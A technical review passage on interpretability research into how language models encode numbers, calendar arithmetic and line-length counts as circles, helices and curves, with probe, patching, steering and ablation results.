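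Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests: the quantity is readable, its shape has strong support, the shape is owned and the output depends on it. One of these cells is for the sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J. Removing that sum's ribbon lowered accuracy by 35.5 points.

The figure of 46 depends heavily on the strict ownership rule and on which related quantities the researchers thought to list, so it isn't a count of the real geometric codes. The researchers used a single prompt and only problems that the model solved correctly. They also looked only at the last token, whereas the main evidence for the helix comes from the number tokens. Their interventions removed or swapped whole sets of directions and did not move an activation along the ribbon. They therefore show that the output depends on the space a ribbon occupies, but not that it depends on the ribbon's shape.

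### Carries as a continuous quantity

These three models encode each number below 100 as a single token, so they never have to write out a carry digit by digit. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time from left to right, adds three ten-digit numbers. To write each digit, the model has to account for the carry from the columns to the right of that digit.

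They found the model seems to represent this carry as a continuous amount. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, so the hundreds column receives 1.51, which the model has to round down to 1. In the final layer, activations with the same column sum lie along a path ordered by this amount, running from one digit to the next. Off-by-one errors were most common when the amount was close to a whole number, as expected if the model's estimate is slightly noisy. A noise level of about 0.05 fitted the pattern with an R² of 0.80.

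Wen and colleagues also pushed activations along a straight line between two neighbouring digits on such a path. The output switched from one digit to the other, and cases near the boundary needed a smaller push. A one-dimensional feature should behave this way, although the detailed test covers only one path in the final layer. They note that 0 and 9 lie far apart in that layer, whereas they would be neighbours on a circle. The final layer has to prepare the choice of a digit token, so its geometry need not match the circles at the number tokens in GPT-J.

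## Periodic number embeddings whose remainders cannot be read linearly

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods of their helix partly from peaks in a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations. Fu and colleagues show that such peaks are weak evidence on their own, because similar peaks appear in their network whose last digits cannot be read linearly, and in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

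### Peaks without a network

The Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, which gives N = 1,000 embeddings e(n). The Fourier transform compares them with a wave of frequency ν, which repeats every 1/ν numbers:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

The *power* at frequency ν is the squared length of F(ν), which sums the contributions from all dimensions of the embedding. A peak at period 10 means that ν = 1/10 has much more power than nearby frequencies.

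*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and similar ones in other pretrained models. Fu and colleagues then found the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers of up to 671 billion parameters, recurrent models such as Mamba, and the older GloVe and FastText word embeddings.

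They also replaced each embedding with a single number, the token's frequency in the training text. The same peaks appeared, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than numbers such as 47. Suppose every multiple of ten were twice as common as any other number, and all the others were equally common. The list of frequencies would then have equally high peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. But you could tell from a number's frequency only whether it ends in 0, so the best possible guess at its last digit would be right 20% of the time.

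A network can learn the peaks from how often each number occurs alone. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number stayed as common as before. The spectrum of its embeddings hardly changed, even though the numbers were no longer related to the words around them.

### A peak measures averages

To see what a peak leaves out, we can sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of the class with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T, which are period T and its harmonics. If T divides N, then

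Φ_T / N = average over r of ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages lie. It gives no information about how widely the members of a class scatter around their average. The theorem of Fu and colleagues has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
2. For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier is right more than 1/T + ε of the time.

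The first part is slightly too strong. Its proof shows that the class averages coincide, so logistic regression, the linear probe used in the experiments, makes the same guess for every number. Another linear classifier might still do better. For example, if four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1 and −1, both classes average zero and there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at zero classifies six of the eight correctly.

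For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with only one dimension:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

Here r is n mod T and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. With T = 10, r is the last digit, and 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. The table works this out for the numbers 0 to 99 with A = 1.

| | B = 0.01 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 37 | 7.03 | 10 |
| Embedding of 73 | 3.07 | 10 |
| Range of numbers ending in 7 | 7.00 to 7.09 | 7 to 16 |
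| Range of numbers ending in 3 | 3.00 to 3.09 | 3 to 12 |
| Power at frequency 1/10 | 262 | 262 |
| Power at the two neighbouring frequencies | below 0.001 | 3.2 and 2.2 |
| Best linear accuracy for the last digit | 100% | 19% |

With B = 0.01, the ten classes form ten tight clusters. With B = 1, each embedding is the sum of the number's two digits, so 37, 73 and 55 all have the embedding 10. The peak at period 10 is exactly as high as before and still far above its neighbours. But there are only 19 different sums, and a classifier can be right about at most one number per sum. If we extend the example to 999, the best accuracy falls to 10.9%, barely above guessing.

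The example works only if A and B act along the same line. On their project page, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on independent axes, but if they were, a linear probe could read the digit along one axis and ignore the other. Scatter within a class makes the classes harder to separate linearly only if it lies in the directions that separate them.

With many dimensions, a probe can look for a direction in which the classes are far apart and their members close together. A standard measure of its best chance is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variance between classes to the variance within them. In the example this ratio is 10,000 for B = 0.01 and 1 for B = 1. If w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest within-class variance along any direction, then

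Φ_T / (N·(T−1)·w_max) ≤ best ratio ≤ Φ_T / (N·w_min)

When the scatter is much wider in some directions than in others, these limits are far apart, and the height of a peak is a weak predictor of whether a probe will succeed.

### Three networks trained on the same text

Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The networks included a transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent network that updates a memory after each token), and Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design with a simpler, linear memory update).

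They report probe results as Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification 100:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

For the last digit, a κ of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. The power and the ratios below come from Fu and colleagues' figures.

| Embedding | Φ₁₀ | Best ratio | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33.8 | 23.3 | 85 |
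| Gated DeltaNet | 24.6 | 20.0 | 78 |
| LSTM | 337.4 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Token frequency alone | 94.0 | 0.05 | 3 |

The LSTM has ten times the transformer's power at period 10 and its harmonics, but its last digits cannot be read linearly. Raw power also grows with the length of the vectors, so the factor of ten may exaggerate the difference. The ratio, which doesn't depend on length, is 80 times lower for the LSTM. Within the LSTM's classes, the variance in the widest direction is 8,569 times that in the narrowest, compared with 122 times for the transformer. The two limits on the ratio therefore differ by a factor of about 77,000 for the LSTM and 1,100 for the transformer.

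The networks in the table also differ in their optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet used Muon, and the LSTM used the more common AdamW. When all three use AdamW, they score 72, 70 and 2, so the optimizer does not explain the gap.

Remainders are "unreadable" here if a linear rule learned from some numbers doesn't carry over to others. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and there are only 1,000 numbers, so a linear function could almost always fit any labels for all of them. Fu and colleagues therefore trained each probe on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest. The LSTM's probe failed on the held-out numbers, which is what we would expect if no common direction encodes the last digit.

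Fu and colleagues also tested whether nonlinear probes could learn the last digit. They used a small neural network with 64 hidden units and a *recursive feature machine*, a kernel method that learns which directions matter. For the LSTM, these scored 2.5 and 2.7. For the transformer, they scored 84 and 90, close to the linear probe. The LSTM's embeddings have a periodic average, but none of the three probes could learn the remainder from them, so the LSTM is not an example of a curved code that linear methods miss.

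### What makes the remainder readable

Changes to the training text had large effects on the probe and almost none on the peaks. The table gives κ for the transformer.

| Training text | n mod 2 | n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96 | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 94 | 77 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 94 | 72 |
| No number can see another | 86 | 45 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 72 | 41 |
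| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 71 | 29 |
| Each number redrawn at random, same frequencies | −6 | 1 |

The words around a number and the other numbers near it both help. The model reached 45 with only the words, when each number was hidden from the others, and 29 with only the order of the numbers, when the number sequences came from other documents. Both results are far below the result with both sources.

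A linear probe also reads some of the three remainders better than others. With unchanged text, κ is 96 for n mod 2 and 85 for n mod 10, but only 64 for n mod 5, even though the last digit determines n mod 5. Taking the predicted last digit modulo 5 would give the right answer at least 87% of the time, whereas the linear probe that predicts n mod 5 directly is right 71% of the time. That probe has to give 2 and 7 the same label. These digits lie opposite each other on a circle of period 10, so the probe has to rely on the waves of period 5 and 5/2.

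Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, were the architectural component that mattered most. Adding them to the LSTM raised its κ for the last digit from 2 to 39, while cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. The older word-embedding methods, trained on the same text, scored between 27 and 29. Changing the optimizer from AdamW to Muon helped the transformer and Gated DeltaNet but slightly hurt Mamba-2, another recurrent model.

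When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on only addition, the tokenizer determined whether the last digit could be read from the embeddings. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the last digit became perfectly readable under both optimizers. With sums below 1,000, so that each number was one token, κ stayed near zero in all four runs. One of those four networks still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, so a transformer can add correctly without a readable last digit in its embeddings.

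Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to wrap-around, which a model must handle when adding longer numbers but not when sums stay below 1,000. In 123,456 + 100,789 = 224,245, the last token of the answer is 456 + 789 with the thousand dropped. Every output token is then a remainder modulo 1,000. Because the model uses the same vectors to read and write numbers, the task shapes the embeddings directly.

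This explains a pressure towards modular arithmetic, but not why the period should be 10. Fu and colleagues argue that high power at period 1,000 and its harmonics brings power at shorter periods with it. But for 1,000 embeddings, the power at period 1,000 and its harmonics is just their total variation, which any set of distinct vectors has. Their experiment with other number bases is better evidence. Training on addition in base 15 made the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable. In base 16, where all the factors above 1 are even, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

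These results do not cast doubt on the number codes of large pretrained transformers. Across eight pretrained models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 8B, two versions of Mamba and DeepSeek-V3, κ for the last digit was at least 99. Most of the smaller models were at chance for n mod 7, but DeepSeek-V3 reached a κ of 84, so remainders can also be readable for moduli that are not factors of ten.

Even when a linear probe can read the last digits of the inputs, it may not be able to read the last digit of the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) probed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B at the position where it is about to answer a + b, for numbers up to 999. A linear probe recovered the last digit of a in 87% of cases and that of b in 98%, but the last digit of the sum in only 13%. With a different fine-tuning procedure, recovery of the sum's last digit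 rose to 85%. We would expect the 13% score if both inputs had reached that position but the model had not yet performed the nonlinear step that combines their angles.

### One wave or a circle

A spectrum also cannot show how many dimensions a periodic code has, because it sums the power over all of them. For example, the number circle of period 10 has the same power at every frequency as a code that stores only √2·cos(2πn/10) along a single direction. But the single-direction code puts 3 and 7 at the same point, and likewise 1 and 9, 2 and 8, and 4 and 6. A linear classifier can therefore get at most six of the ten digits right, while on the circle it gets all ten. Spectral peaks alone don't show that the remainder is linearly readable or that the code is a two-dimensional feature.

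A successful linear probe also doesn't show that the embeddings form a circle. If each last digit had its own perpendicular direction, a linear probe would read it perfectly and the spectrum would still have peaks at period 10 and its harmonics. Fu and colleagues also trained a circular probe, like the one Engels and colleagues used for weekdays. It was right 84% of the time after training on nine-digit addition and 11% after training on three-digit addition. A circular probe would also succeed on ten perpendicular directions, because a linear map can send each of them to its own angle.

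Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. Both groups, however, also removed periodic components and measured the damage. Zhou and colleagues worked with a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260, which got 99.7% of sums right. They looked at how each layer changes the scores of the possible answers, and filtered out waves of different periods from those changes:

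- Without the waves of period 10 or shorter, accuracy fell to 27%. Removing them from the attention layers alone caused errors smaller than 6.
- Without the longer waves, accuracy fell to 6%. Removing them from the neuron layers alone caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right.

These waves run over the candidate answers, so they bear directly on the output, unlike a peak in the embeddings.

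Zhou and colleagues also have evidence that pretrained number embeddings help with addition. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained on addition from random weights. When it started with pretrained embeddings, which were held fixed, and random weights elsewhere, it reached 100% in all five runs. This doesn't show that the periodic part caused the improvement, since pretrained embeddings contain much else. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* found that deviations from the wave pattern explain some of the models' arithmetic errors, and that moving the imprecise embeddings onto the pattern made the models more accurate.

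## How Llama adds months and weekdays

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would with plain numbers, and only then turning 14 into February. Language models place the months on a ring, so Llama might instead have gone halfway round it, much as small networks trained on modular addition add by combining angles on circles.

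### Counting past December

Llama answered questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, as well as plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The calendar questions combined every starting point with every step up to two full cycles, which is 24 months in the case of months. For steps of at most one cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Over the full range, accuracy depended heavily on whether the count passed the end of the cycle.

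| Task | All questions | Count stays within the cycle | Count passes the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

On a ring, going from November to March is the same turn as going from January to May. Feucht and colleagues take the gap in accuracy between counts that pass the end of the year and counts that don't as a sign that the months still have a first and a last member for the model. This is only suggestive, because counts that pass the end also tend to involve larger steps. Wording also affects accuracy, which fell to 19% for steps of up to twelve months when the question was about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth.

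### Learning which directions carry the month

The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find where the addition happens. DAS, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), is a kind of activation patching for cases where nobody knows in advance which part of the activation to replace.

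The method starts from a guess about the variables in the calculation, here the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. To find the directions that carry the starting month, it works as follows:

1. Take two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April". Putting October into the second prompt should change its answer from June to December.
2. Choose k perpendicular directions in activation space. Replace the second prompt's values along them with those of the first prompt, and leave the rest of the activation alone.
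3. Run the remaining layers and adjust the directions by gradient descent, so that the model answers December as reliably as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat the swap on new pairs of prompts. The share of predicted answers is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the first and second prompts, and the columns of R are the k directions, the new activation is

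h = h₂ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₂)

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1 to show why the directions have to be learned. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two resulting values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94). If we replace the first value with the one from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, the total is 1.54 and the output is "false", although both inputs should now count as 1. The swap fails because each value mixes the two inputs. If we undo the rotation, swap the first value and rotate again, the total is 1.88 and the output is "true".

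DAS can mislead researchers about what a set of directions encodes. In another of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, directions that seemed to encode whether one word implies another turned out to encode each word separately.

### The inputs combine at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues applied DAS at the last token of the prompt. The number of months to add arrives there around layer 15, and the starting month follows. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping the eight dimensions DAS found for the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93.4% of test pairs. Doing the same for the number of months gave the predicted answer in 97.5%.

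Just after these neurons, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping eight dimensions for the answer now worked in 85.2% of pairs. The drop makes it unlikely that the answer's directions just hold the two inputs side by side. Weekdays, hours and plain sums changed at the same layer, although the researchers could not separate the two inputs as cleanly for plain sums.

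They then used circular probes to look for the ring, and found it at the month token throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. The probes searched only the five directions along which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a ring in other directions. The stronger evidence comes from moving sums between tasks.

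### Month fourteen

Fourteen and two are different numbers but the same point on the month ring. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model represents the answer to "six months after August" as 14 or 2 at layer 18. They copied the part of the activation that carries the answer into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model output 14.

Over all the month questions, this kind of swap produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never produced a month. Questions whose answer was September gave 9 or 21, depending on the sum behind them, and a code of period 12 could not distinguish those two numbers. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, as it did for "twenty months after October", the correct sum still appeared in 63% of swaps. Many of the model's mistakes therefore arise when it converts a sum into a month,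 not when it adds.

The swap also works in the other direction. Copying the answer part from "6+8=" into a month question made the model output February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, are what we would expect from circles. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for plain sums. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 land on the same point of every circle. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds digit because calendar questions never need it.

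Weekdays provide much weaker evidence than months because they have no obvious numbering. The swaps make sense only if Monday counts as 5, while the steering experiment described next worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers chose these numberings because they fitted the results, and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

### Steering with probes trained on plain sums

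For this experiment, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums only, to read the cosine and sine of the sum for every period up to 150. They then used the probes' directions to change the sum inside calendar questions. To replace the sum n with another number m, they moved the activation to a new point on each circle:

( α·r·cos(2πm/T), α·r·sin(2πm/T) )

Here r is the original distance from the centre and α is the strength of the change. For example, the sum in "four months after March" is 7, so setting m = 6 should change the answer from July to June.

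On average, probability moved to the intended month, weekday or hour, so directions learned from plain sums also affect calendar answers. But the researchers had to set α to 10, and the intervention had little effect on some prompts, such as "three months after January". They suggest that these features alone may not override what later layers compute. The DAS swaps needed no amplification, so the probes may also have captured only part of the code for the sum.

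The need for a large α agrees with Olah's scaling condition. A point at the same angle but ten times as far from the centre acted as a stronger version of the same number, not a different one.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Each neuron in layer 18 adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the activation. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose direction lies largely within the space that carries the answer to plain sums. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 passed a threshold they chose by eye. Sixteen of these also passed it for months, and fifteen for weekdays. The table shows accuracy when the researchers switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer.

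| Task | Intact | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, steps of 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, steps of 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, steps of 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks, but the model still does much better than guessing without them, so it must have other ways to reach some answers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is typical of language models, in which several parallel mechanisms often contribute to one output and none is indispensable.

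A neuron of this type computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one of them through a function similar to a ReLU, and multiplies the results. Combining two angles requires this multiplication. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one weighted sum mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. In one of them, the first sum is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds strongly when the total also leaves a remainder of 1.

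Six of the neurons have period 5. For "four hours after 18:00", their output directions, weighted by activity, add up to a vector close to 144 degrees on the period-5 circle, which is the angle for 22. Other groups do the same for periods 2, 10 and 20. The period-2 group has only two neurons, and switching them off in month questions moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

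The researchers clustered the neurons by the directions they write to and got one cluster for each period, with perpendicular directions for different clusters. The model therefore computes the last digit's circles separately, even though they are statistically dependent and the test of Engels and colleagues would group them into one feature. Within a period, the neurons did not divide into a cosine group and a sine group, which favours treating each circle's plane as a single unit.

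Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found many of the same neurons with a different method. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's answers to arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included 61% to 93% of the neurons Feucht and colleagues had found. They also searched ten million ordinary prompts, without specifying any task, for groups of neurons that are often influential together. One group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 does addition. In a text about 43 active cases that ended with "40 at the border and", switching off this group changed the model's next word from "three" to "four".

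### The model reads the ring but does not turn it

Engels and colleagues changed calendar answers by writing a different day or month onto the ring. They did this at the day or month token in early layers, before the model adds anything. The result of Feucht and colleagues is compatible with this because it concerns a later stage. By layer 18, the month acts as a number at the last token. For instance, one neuron of period 10 responds the same way to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00. Replacing August with March on the ring would therefore change the sum from 6 + 8 to 6 + 3.

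Converting the ring to a number takes more than copying, because the adding neurons need the month's parity, which no linear function of the ring's two coordinates can compute. The same is true of parity on the digit circle. Engels and colleagues had erased everything at the month token except the position on the ring, and the answers still changed as expected. If Llama 3 8B, one of the two models they tested this way, adds the way Llama-3.1-8B does, its layers must compute the parity nonlinearly from that position.

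In their abstract, Engels and colleagues call the circles "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". Their interventions support this for the input, but at least in Llama-3.1-8B, the month circle is not the unit of computation for the addition. The model adds with other circles, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The findings of Feucht and colleagues therefore revise the account of which circles the model adds with, but leave the case for multi-dimensional features largely intact. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how its later layers turn 14 into February.

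Models don't always use the curved part of a number code. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model's number activations lie on a curve, but the researchers could change its choice by patching a single direction for each number. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two directions span a plane, and twelve neurons then do most of the comparing. Each number therefore has a one-dimensional code, and the two codes are added together, as the original hypothesis describes. The task may favour such a code because the two numbers always had different tens digits, so the model never needed the last digit.

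### Along the curve or straight across

*Steering* means pushing an activation towards a chosen value to change the output, usually by adding a fixed vector. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works better when it follows the ring instead. They used Llama-3.1-8B at layer 28 of 32, where the last token's activations form a ring for the answer.

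For each weekday, they averaged the activations from all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along this curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's output at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

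They also fitted a curve through the model's normal outputs and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. For weekdays, the average was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. For months, it was 0.36 on the curved path and 1.09 on the straight one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the straight method replaced the whole activation, while the curved method changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation.

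Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering should follow the curve instead of assuming a flat space. This counts against a single weekday direction but is compatible with the additive reading, because a circle can be a sum of two fixed directions and a straight line between two of its points still cuts through the inside. On an ideal flat ring, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the center, so every day gets a weak score there.

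The teleportation is harder to explain with a flat ring. Suppose the model scored each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday would each score 0.05, so the answer would still pass through the days in between. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, Monday's score would fall as Thursday's rose, and the days between them would never score highest. The jumps suggest that the days are partly separate at layer 28, as we might expect so close to the point where the model outputs a word.

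The smooth path doesn't show that the ring is continuous either, because the fitted curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the path they found was closer to the curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. But that sequence also had to include the days in between, so seven separate features could give a similar result.

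### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the curved steering at the weekday token in layer 2 of the same model. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also found that small changes to the activation affected layer 28 least along seven spokes running outwards through the weekdays.

They also ran the test missing from the "very early on Monday" experiment on Mistral, giving the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day on the ring. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Pushing the activation equally far in a direction outside the ring's plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Mentioning a clock time does shift a day slightly around the ring, by at most 6.3 degrees, but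 adding "very rainy" also shifts it. The points between days are therefore poor evidence that the ring represents continuous time.

Distance from the centre seems to carry meaning. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation at the full stop stayed in one day's direction but moved closer to the centre as the sentence became less certain. When the two days named were two days apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, with little change in angle. This fits Olah's scaling condition, which the grid experiment on Mistral could not test.

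Gupta and colleagues also found support for additivity. They took short web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the context mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together and preserved their arrangement, as would happen if each activation were the sum of a weekday part and a context part.

These results fit seven one-dimensional features that share a plane better than they fit one continuous angle. The sensitivity measurements are the least certain evidence, because the researchers question whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays also have only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested a quantity that varies continuously, such as colour.

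## Character counts on a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text. This count ranges from 1 to 150, so it has far more values than the weekday. The model's activations for these counts lie along a curve that resembles a helix, although the task involves no written numbers.

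### When to break a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. In the researchers' main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the sentence were about element 50 instead, "tin" would fit.

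The prompt doesn't include the line width or the length of each token. To predict a line break, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, work out how many remain, and compare that with the length of the next word. In tests on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

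### Six dimensions for 150 counts

After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. If all counts up to 150 were equally common, the typical error would be about five characters. A linear probe can also read a position from a curve made of waves, as with the years studied by Karkada and colleagues, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single line.

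To find the shape of the code, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explain 95% of the variance. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. They also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, whose typical error is again about five characters. Six components explain 82% of the variance of the probes' weights.

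The cosine similarity of two averages is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts even further apart. This produces faint stripes on both sides of the diagonal in a table of all pairs. The researchers call this pattern *ringing*, the signal-processing term for oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

### Why a packed curve ripples

The explanation starts with an idealised circle of 150 positions. Each position should have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, so that the model doesn't confuse distant counts. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but five dimensions only allow an approximation. The best one keeps the five strongest principal components of the table of desired similarities.

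This table has the same shift symmetry as the month scores of Karkada and colleagues, so its components are again sines and cosines. Five dimensions can hold a constant and two number circles, with periods 150 and 75. A narrow peak of similarity also requires many faster waves, which cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the faster waves, the slow ones remain visible far from the peak.

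Suppose, for example, that the desired similarity falls steadily from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 15. Keeping the best five dimensions gives these cosine similarities:

| Distance between positions | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 150 dimensions | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In 5 dimensions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.17 |

Like the month ring, the curve ripples because it contains faster waves. But the similarities show ringing because the fastest waves are missing. The curve in 150 dimensions bends the most, and its similarities show no ringing.

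Olah had warned in his note for Anthropic that researchers who see a clean shape in the first few principal components may be tempted to dismiss the other components as noise, although those may be needed to keep the points the right distances apart.

A simulation produced the same pattern without any Fourier analysis. It placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in its similarity table. Narrowing the zone of attraction increased the ringing. Haiku's ringing also increases from layer 0 to layer 3, as its count becomes more precise.

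Waves also describe Haiku's curve well. They explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice by this measure. As with the number helix, the fit matters because it needs only a few waves. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests a similar fit on the curved-line detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where the second and third waves were about a hundred times stronger than noise alone would produce.

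The circle construction shows that ringing follows if a model has to make sharp distinctions in few dimensions, but it doesn't explain why Haiku uses about six dimensions for the count. The account based on word statistics helps less here than it did for months, because a character count is not a word with its own embedding. The model has to compute it from token lengths.

### Packed waves and base-10 waves

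The number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark is also made of waves, but with periods 100, 10, 5 and 2. For the same 100 numbers, a packed code with four circles would use the four slowest waves, with periods 100, 50, 33.3 and 25.

The choice of periods determines which numbers have similar codes. If all four circles have equal weight, two numbers that are ten apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95 in the base-10 code and exactly 0 in the packed code. The base-10 similarity is useful for arithmetic because the two numbers share a last digit. The rebound in similarity in a packed code carries no such information, since a count of 20 characters has no special relationship to a count of 95.

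Researchers have since found similar counting curves in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped text at 150 characters and measured how fast the curve turns in the plane of its first two components. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one full turn took about 155 characters. T-Tech notes that this is close to the line width, but any curve that makes about one turn over the measured range would give a similar figure. So the models don't necessarily count in units of 155 the way they add in units of ten.

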